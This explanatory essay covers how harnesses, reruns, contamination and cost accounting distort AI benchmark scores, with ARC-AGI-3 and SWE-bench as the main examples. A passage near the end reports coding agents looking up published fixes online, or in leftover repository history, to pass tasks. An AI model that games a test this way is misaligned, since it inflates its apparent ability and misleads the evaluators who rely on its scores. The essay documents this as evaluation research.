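OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games after solving open problems in mathematics and finishing a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its staff found when they read the attempts and changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the private reasoning in the conversation so that the model can consult it at the next move. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

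On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With the two settings on, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much output text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The official 7.8% does not belong in that comparison because it is the leaderboard score, and the leaderboard uses the semi-private games. OpenAI's post gives both 13.3% and 38.3% as results on the public set, so those two differ only in the harness. Their ratio is about 2.9, which matches the tripling in the post's title. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make the gain look fivefold.

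| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the last score in this table with Opus 5's 30.2% and reported that OpenAI's model was ahead. The two results come from different games and different harnesses, so they can't show which model is better. There is also no safe way to convert one score into the other, because the benchmark's paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

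ARC Prize set its rules because it wanted to know how well an AI copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for. Engineers can put so much of their own knowledge into a harness that the score reflects their knowledge rather than the AI's ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a "harness" that replays human solutions and gets 100% on the public games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded the organisation, made a related argument at the launch. He argued that if ordinary people can solve a new game without instructions or tools, a truly general AI should not need special help with it either (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

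OpenAI argued that a test should match the way a model is trained and deployed. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. If a test removes that reasoning, it measures a configuration that OpenAI's products do not use. The company gains from a higher score, but it published the official result next to its own and explained what it had changed.

OpenAI seems to have had the better argument on the narrow question of discarded reasoning, even by ARC Prize's standards. The testing policy aims at the same procedure for people and machines, and no human tester had to forget her thinking after every move. ARC Prize could reply that the model was free to write anything it would need later into its visible reply, and that a general intelligence would learn to do so. That skill is reasonable to test, but it amounts to note-taking under an unusual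 handicap, and few leaderboard readers would have guessed that it was part of the score.

Under OpenAI's rule, each company's model runs with that company's preferred settings, so the conditions are no longer identical and a ranking may partly reflect who has the better settings. But using identical software does not guarantee equal conditions either. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it had, Anthropic's model had a working memory and OpenAI's did not, even though both ran in the same harness.

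Chollet's response largely settled the principle. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. He said that letting companies use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but that this was acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

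### General, or made for the benchmark

Retained reasoning and compaction clearly pass Chollet's test, because they existed for other purposes, any customer can switch them on, and neither contains a strategy for the games. The harness that replays human solutions clearly fails it. ARC Prize has entered harnesses from both ends of this range on its community leaderboard, where anyone can post scores on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists 5.2% for OpenClaw, an agent harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games and equipped with memory and code execution. A "Human Intelligence Harness", into which ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could, scored 95.3%.

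Most harnesses fall somewhere between. Researchers at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its own play. They developed it on three public games and solved all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of a game called TR87, the score went from 0% without the harness to 97.1% with it, but on another game, BP35, the score was 0% either way.

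This example gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that hand-built harnesses work only on games their builders knew. The Decoder presented it as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper similarly concludes that gains on games the builders had seen do not carry over to others. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper names as used for development. If the researchers really had not seen TR87, their harness carried over to at least one new game and failed on another. That is still a good reason not to treat 97.1% as a measure of general ability.

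The idea behind the Duke harness has also lasted. ARC Prize awarded its first mid-competition prize of 2026 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, and compared the method to Duke's. Its paper prize in December went to Alexis Fox, who led the work on the Duke harness, and colleagues. Their system gives a model the full history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.

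An evaluator therefore can't classify a harness by its origin alone. A better criterion is whether the harness overfits to the domain, which the paper describes as raising the ARC-AGI-3 score without improving performance on anything else. An evaluator can check this by running the same harness, unchanged, on games its builders never saw and then on a different kind of task. If the gain disappears, most of it came from the builders' knowledge of the benchmark.

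NVIDIA calls AVO a general-purpose architecture, and it may be one, but testing how much the unchanged system helps Opus 5 on other long tasks would help show whether it is. Readers should also check which games each score covers, because the 30% baseline matches the official score on the semi-private set, which outside companies ordinarily cannot run themselves.

Rules about harnesses cannot detect whether a model has been trained on similar games. A company could generate millions of such games, train a model on them, and then report a high score using the simplest harness. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the numbering or the benchmark. To guard against this, ARC Prize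 makes the private games unlike the public ones, which probably helps more than any rule about harnesses could.

Whether a harness is general matters for some purposes and not for others. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent made for ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The agent ran a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together. The score is weak evidence that the Qwen model has general intelligence, because so much of the preparation was aimed at one kind of task. It is much better evidence of what a capable person can get from a freely available model by working towards a single goal.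 A misuser would work in the same way, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on what a misuser could do should build the harness for the task and not worry about overfitting.

### Two harnesses and two rankings

ARC Prize resolved the dispute by publishing both kinds of result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores in two harnesses and announced that future results would be labeled by harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra preserve its reasoning between requests and compact the older history. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a way to compare models under equal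 conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness as a way to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

On the semi-private games, Astra's best results were 62.7% for about $26,000 in the Standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare results across each row below. Costs in the rows are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

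| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning, and even with none it beat the best Standard result by 34 points. Without the adapter, effort mattered a lot, although low effort did worse than none. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, without averaging, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, with the adapter. That probably explains much of why the better score also cost less.

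OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9% score and did not name the harness in that opening. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol then spread. Constantin, a journalist at The Next Web, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that her own outlet had printed them side by side. The like-for-like scores are 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra. That is still an eightfold improvement in under two months, with no adapter involved, so her headline gives the harness too much credit.

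The newest ARC-AGI-3 scores vary widely with the choice of boundary. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table covering releases up to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The table puts all ARC-AGI-3 scores, including GPT-5.6's old 7.8%, in one column and doesn't label the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the Standard results that ARC Prize released in December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 100% came with the adapter, scores 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, scores 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without it.

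OpenAI's model comes first in one ranking and Anthropic's in the other. Developers who run every company's model through the same plain interface have a reason to prefer Fable 5.2, at least for work that resembles these games. If they can use each provider's own features instead, the scores barely separate the leading models, and comparing prices might be more useful.

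## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, so the score alone can't show how much each contributed. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness changed which company's model came first. Research on other tasks seems to disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping one widely used coding harness for another changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness.

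### One harness, a full grid and a rerun

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same harness. This keeps any model from having better software than the others, but the ranking holds only for that harness, which may suit some models more than others. This design also can't show how much the harness contributes, because the harness never changes.

A full grid runs every model in every harness. The smallest has two models and two harnesses, for four combinations. A grid shows how much scores change with the model and with the harness, and whether the same harness is best for every model. Grids get expensive quickly as models and harnesses are added. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven harnesses on 350 coding tasks, three times each, for a total of 22,050 attempts.

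Both designs need reruns, because scores vary even when the model, harness, tasks and settings stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a setup, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next piece of text, did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences on the servers can still change a word.

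A difference of one word can decide whether an agent solves a task. In two runs at temperature zero, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later edited the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Evaluators need more runs to detect smaller improvements. For a typical setup, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 36 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement. A two-point improvement requires nine runs of each agent, and a five-point improvement requires two.

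### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

*MedicalHarness* gives a formula that splits the score of each run into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the overall mean, and a harness's effect is its average across all models minus the same mean. The interaction is the difference between the actual average for a model-harness pair and the score predicted by adding both effects to the overall mean. Run-to-run variation is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, the variances of these four parts add up to the total variance, so an evaluator can report each as a share of the total.

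Model and harness can interact, so the better harness may depend on the model. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 98 scientific research tasks in both Claude Code (Anthropic's coding harness) and Codex (OpenAI's). GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower. The two harnesses' average scores across the four models differed by less than 0.1 points. An evaluator who compared only these averages would have concluded that the choice of harness made no difference.

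Liu and Han published four results that serve as a small worked example. Each score is the percentage of the same 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks that were solved. Each DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score is the average of two runs, while each Qwen3.8-27B score comes from a single run.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
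| Harness average | 80.55 | 76.85 | 78.7 |

DeepSeek's average is 8 points above Qwen's, so the model effects are +4 and −4. Mini-SWE-agent's average is 3.7 points above OpenCode's, so the harness effects are +1.85 and −1.85. With an overall average of 78.7, the predicted score for Qwen in mini-SWE-agent is 78.7 − 4 + 1.85, or 76.55. It actually scored 79.3, so the interaction is +2.75. The interaction has the same size in every cell of a two-by-two grid, so it is also +2.75 for DeepSeek in OpenCode and −2.75 for the other two pairs.

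Squaring the standard deviations of 4, 1.85 and 2.75 gives variances of 16.0, 3.4 and 7.6, so the model accounts for 59% of the total variance, the harness for 13% and their interaction for 28%. With so few runs, part of each share is due to chance.

The interaction between model and harness matters to anyone choosing between these models. DeepSeek leads Qwen by 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 13.5 in OpenCode, so the average lead of 8 points is a poor guide for users of either harness. In Claude Code, the lead is about 5 points.

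### Evidence that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* first draws on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. Adding one search tool raised scores by about two points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

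The paper acknowledges that leaderboards can't show what caused these gaps, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. It therefore adds a controlled experiment that pairs each of three models with each of three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per pair. The minimal harness keeps the full history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness compresses the history and retries failed calls. The full harness also has the model check its own work, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier saved state.

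| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. With the same harness, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the two runs of each model-harness pair scored within a point of each other.

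The ratio of 7.8 understates the contrast between harness and model variance in this grid. *MedicalHarness* proves that both average variances include the interaction between model and harness, which pulls their ratio towards one. Without the interaction, the harness variance is about 30 times the model variance, but this ratio is unstable because the model variance is so small.

Each model comes first in one of the three harnesses. The paper compares every pair of models across every pair of harnesses, and the order reverses in six of the nine comparisons. Two of the six reversals depend on a half-point gap, or one solved attempt out of 200, between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness.

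The grid's design made a large ratio likely. The researchers chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard and deliberately used harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. The result is good evidence that a team with a bare harness can gain more by improving it than by switching between similar models. It is much weaker evidence about choosing between two mature harnesses.

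### Mature harnesses compared with reruns

Liu and Han studied the choice of harness by running seven models in three harnesses, each largely as its developers ship it. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long built-in instructions, file tools and automatic summaries of old history. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and no help managing its history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 445 others. Liu and Han reran every model at least once, and reran five in all three harnesses.

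No harness led consistently on the 45 hard tasks. Each of the three came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. The three harnesses' averages across models were within 1.5 points of each other. On the larger set, eight of the 12 comparisons (four models, three pairs of harnesses) ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

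The results on individual tasks support the same conclusion. On the hard tasks, a rerun switched the outcome between pass and fail for a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also switched 13%, and swapping the model switched 26%. There was also no sign that one harness reliably solved tasks that another failed. In 12 cases, one harness solved a task and the other failed it in both runs of the pair. The same harness succeeded both times in five of these cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven.

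The conditions were not quite equal, because Claude Code has to reach other companies' models through a compatibility layer. If that layer had lowered its scores, Claude Code should have beaten the other harnesses when running Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't need the layer. With that model, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in each of three runs, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about two points higher than both, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

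Some pairs were clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

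With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. This was the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true gap. On the other 445 tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

The harnesses sometimes differed much more in cost than in solved tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in one run and 4 times as much in the other, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. One source of the differences is the text a harness sends at every step before any history, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a short prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash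 took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens.

### How far the results conflict

Other grids help explain the disagreement. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 general work tasks, once each. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B. No harness was best for all ten models.

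The table below applies the formula to five grids. The *MedicalHarness* shares come from that paper, which attributes another 18% to run-to-run variation. The other rows use published averages, so their shares still include some run-to-run variation, especially in the interaction column. The *Claw-SWE-Bench* row leaves out one harness that an automated method had tuned on the test tasks, and the *Harness-Bench* row covers the eight models with similar average scores.

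| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*: 3 similar models, 3 harnesses from bare to full | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Yao and colleagues: 8 similar models, 7 existing harnesses | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| *MedicalHarness*: 5 open models, 5 existing harnesses | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Zheng and colleagues: 3 models, 6 existing harnesses | 75% | 19% | 6% |
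| Liu and Han, larger task set: 4 models, 3 existing harnesses | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The model's share depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. It is 94% in the last row largely because the weakest and strongest models are about 25 points apart. In *Harness-Bench*, it rises from 31% to about half when the two weaker models are added back. A share from one grid is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, and comparing differences in points is safer.

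The four models in the last row differ in ability, so that row does not refute a claim about models of similar ability. The *Harness-Bench* row is a fairer test. The model and the harness account for about equal shares of the variance there, which supports the weaker claim that, among similar models, the harness can matter about as much as the model. Even this result depends largely on the poor performance of Nanobot, a lightweight harness that accounts for about three-quarters of the harness variance in that row.

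Mature harnesses are not always interchangeable either. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the Hermes Agent harness came first with all three models, and with Qwen 3.6-flash it beat the weakest harness by 24.3 points. Each harness-model pair was run three times, so that gap is unlikely to be luck. But Hermes Agent led the runner-up, OpenClaw, by only 1.9 points with each model, and in *Harness-Bench* it came first with just one model in ten.

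The kind of task also matters. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, but it was the worst of three with the same model on the larger set of bug fixes. Its lead over Claude Code in *Harness-Bench* was only 3.4 points, based on single runs, and the two studies may have used different settings. Still, OpenCode's rank in one study did not predict its rank in the other.

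*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found some of the largest gaps between harnesses. GAIA is a set of general questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three planned attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The interaction between model and harness was statistically significant. Opus gained more than the two smaller Claude models on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

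The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in the provider's software, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Tools are part of the harness, so this is still a harness difference, but we can't tell from Starace's data how much of the gap came from dividing the work into roles.

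Many of the large effects seem to come from harnesses that prevent a model from finishing. *MedicalHarness* compared answer rates for two kinds of task, clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories. In nine of ten comparisons, harnesses differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions that all of them answered. OpenCode's cut-off responses and the minimal harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* fit this pattern. The minimal harness often used up its limit of 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300.

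The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. A model can score many points lower in a bare harness, while mature harnesses usually give similar scores on bug fixing, with exceptions that depend on the model. For choosing between mature harnesses, Liu and Han's evidence is stronger because they tested real products and compared each swap with reruns, but it covers only three harnesses and mostly one benchmark.

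### How large a difference 45 tasks can detect, and 445

When two harnesses run the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree help show which is better. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, two harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks, or about six out of 45. If all six favour the same harness, the probability of such a one-sided result by luck is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, which just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Five out of five would not meet it, because the probability would be about 6%.

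A comparison on 45 tasks therefore needs at least six disagreements to detect a difference between harnesses. At a disagreement rate of 14%, it would detect one only 62% of the time, even if one harness won every disagreement. It detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time.

With 445 tasks, the same rate gives about 62 disagreements. A 5-point difference means the disagreements split roughly 42 to 20, and the test detects a difference of that size about four times out of five. Detecting smaller differences takes more tasks or more runs. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, advertised that its own harness scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. One run of each harness on 445 tasks would usually miss a real gain of that size.

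Rerunning 45 tasks many times gives a precise score on those tasks, but those tasks may happen to suit one harness. A claim about coding in general also needs more tasks, preferably from more than one benchmark.

### When the agent can look up the answer

The fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public on GitHub, and agents in Liu and Han's early runs had web access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). Of the scored attempts that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

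Web access made the answer part of the system being tested. An attempt could succeed because the model found the fix and copied it, so the pass rate didn't measure how much debugging the model had done. Web access could also have distorted comparisons, since some models looked up fixes far more often than others, and a harness with a good web search tool could have scored higher for that reason alone. Liu and Han discarded all pass rates from these runs and blocked network access for the rest of the study. They did this in the network settings because a prompt instruction would have worked only if the model obeyed it.

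Even with web access blocked, an agent may still be able to find the fix. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments still contained the project's later version history, which included it. After they removed this history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. None of the eight models they checked scored higher. These were single runs, so the smallest drop could be chance, but the largest is hard to explain that way.

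### Signs that a score credits the wrong part

If a harness comparison is run only once, the difference it finds may be due to chance, even if it is statistically significant. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks twice. In the first run, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

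Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 and 0.70 in the same two runs, so each model beat the other once.

Ranking models that ran in different harnesses doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In *SciWorkBench*, the top two entries are GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with 57.38, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, with 57.31. Each model ran only in its own maker's harness, so the scores show that the two products are practically tied, but not which model is better. For the four models that ran in both harnesses, the choice of harness changed the score by 5.6 to 15.5 points, so either of the top two models might score quite differently in the other's harness.

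A very low score may come from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues first connected the OpenClaw harness, running GLM 5.1, to their benchmark with a bare adapter that required the model to write its changes in a strict patch format. The benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line ending, and the agent scored 19.3%. Their full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then collected the changes itself. With the same model and harness, the score rose to 71.2%, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply. A reader who saw only the first score could have wrongly blamed GLM 5.1 or OpenClaw. The share of answers that the benchmark could not read or apply would have revealed the problem.

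## Counting compute, attempts and energy in efficiency claims

Liu and Han found that two harnesses can fix about the same number of bugs at very different costs, so anyone choosing between them needs to know the cost as well as the score. The reported cost also depends on what is counted. A company can report the cost of the run that succeeded and leave out the runs that failed, or report the cost of a final training run and leave out the research that led to it.

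Life-cycle assessment, the method environmental engineers use to add up a product's effects from raw material to waste, has two ideas that help here. The first is the functional unit, a precise statement of what counts as one unit of output. Paints are better compared per square metre of wall kept painted for 20 years than per litre, because a litre of one paint may cover twice as much wall as a litre of another and last twice as long. The second is a rule in ISO 14044, the international standard for these assessments, that products being compared must share a functional unit and have equivalent boundaries. For example, an assessor who counts the factory's heating for one paint must count it for the other.

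AI efficiency can be measured per token, prompt, attempt or solved task, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. Model B costs $5 per million tokens, uses 1 million per attempt and succeeds in half. Model A costs a fifth as much per token and slightly less per attempt ($4 against $5), but each solved task costs $20 with model A and $10 with model B.

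Solved tasks differ in significance, and a plain count of solutions would give a minor result the same weight as a major one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a set of unsolved research problems used to test AI, sorts the problems into tiers of significance on the advice of mathematicians.

### Repeated attempts

The pass@k calculation for the login repair works for any success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

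1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 5% per attempt rises quickly.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

This model fails 19 times out of 20, but it almost always succeeds at least once within 100 attempts. A report that gives only one of these results omits information a reader would want.

The formula applies to a single task with a known p, and an average success rate over many tasks can't be used as p. Suppose a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Its average is also 5%, but 100 attempts at each task still solve only 5% of them. If it instead solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is the same, but 100 attempts at each task solve about half of them. To report what 100 attempts achieve, an evaluator has to run them or at least measure each task's success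 rate.

Repeated attempts also require a way to identify correct answers, since a user who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has only a 5% chance of getting a correct one. A checker that makes mistakes helps less as the task gets harder. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 72% of the answers it accepts are correct when the success rate is 5%. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 5% are correct, because there are far more wrong answers. Repeated attempts therefore work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking.

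### What one success costs

At a success rate of p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. If someone pays for each attempt and then pays to check it, the average bill is:

cost per success = (run cost + checking cost) / p

If a run costs $3, an expert check costs $50 and 5% of runs succeed, each success takes 20 attempts on average. At $53 per attempt, that comes to $1,060. A developer who quotes $3 has counted only the run that worked. Counting the failed runs but not the checks gives $60, which is still far too low.

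Checking makes up $1,000 of that bill, so halving the price of a run with a cheaper model saves only $30, while doubling the success rate saves $530. The best investment might be an automatic test that screens answers before the expert sees them. If the test costs 10 cents and never makes a mistake, the expert checks one answer per success and the cost falls to $112. If it still passes every correct answer but also lets through 2% of wrong ones, the cost is about $131.

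The formula assumes that work stops at the first success. Someone who launches 100 attempts at once and has an expert check them all pays $5,300, probably for several solutions to the same problem. When tasks differ in difficulty, it is safer to skip p and divide total spending, including spending on tasks the model never solved, by the number of tasks solved.

### Out of about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and 27% have solutions to special cases. Retraction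 Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also undermined two others that depended on it.

| Ratio | Value | Statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 372 of about 4,000 problems | 9% | The model made some progress on about one in 11 of the problems it tried |
| 234 of about 4,000 problems | 6% | It fully solved about one in 17 |
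| 234 of 372 problems | 63% | Most of the problems in the release have full solutions |
| 3 of 722 manuscripts | 0.4% | OpenAI withdrew very few manuscripts within a day |

The denominator of the 63% excludes the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress, so the figure is not an overall success rate. The 0.4% includes only errors that people found in the first day and thought serious enough to justify a withdrawal, which makes it unsuitable as an error rate. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. The 722 figure counts documents, and there are nearly two for each problem.

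None of these ratios gives the share of all open problems that the model could solve, because they depend on how OpenAI picked its 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The second list may have been harder, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model got worse.

The compute figure has the same gap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Both figures are averages per result and leave out the problems that failed. If a failed problem used as much compute as a successful one, including the failures raises the total to about 32 hours and $1,100 to $11,000 per result, and to about 51 hours per full solution.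 The failures may have used more if the model kept going until it ran out of budget, or less if it stopped early. Even $11,000 is cheap for a result that mathematicians had sought for years, so the release is impressive by any of these counts.

An average is also a poor guide to the most important results. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that this proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. For a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, OpenAI reported 88 hours between launching the first agents and reaching the result, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. That figure is elapsed time, during which many agents worked on several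 famous problems at once, so it can't be compared with the three hours of compute.

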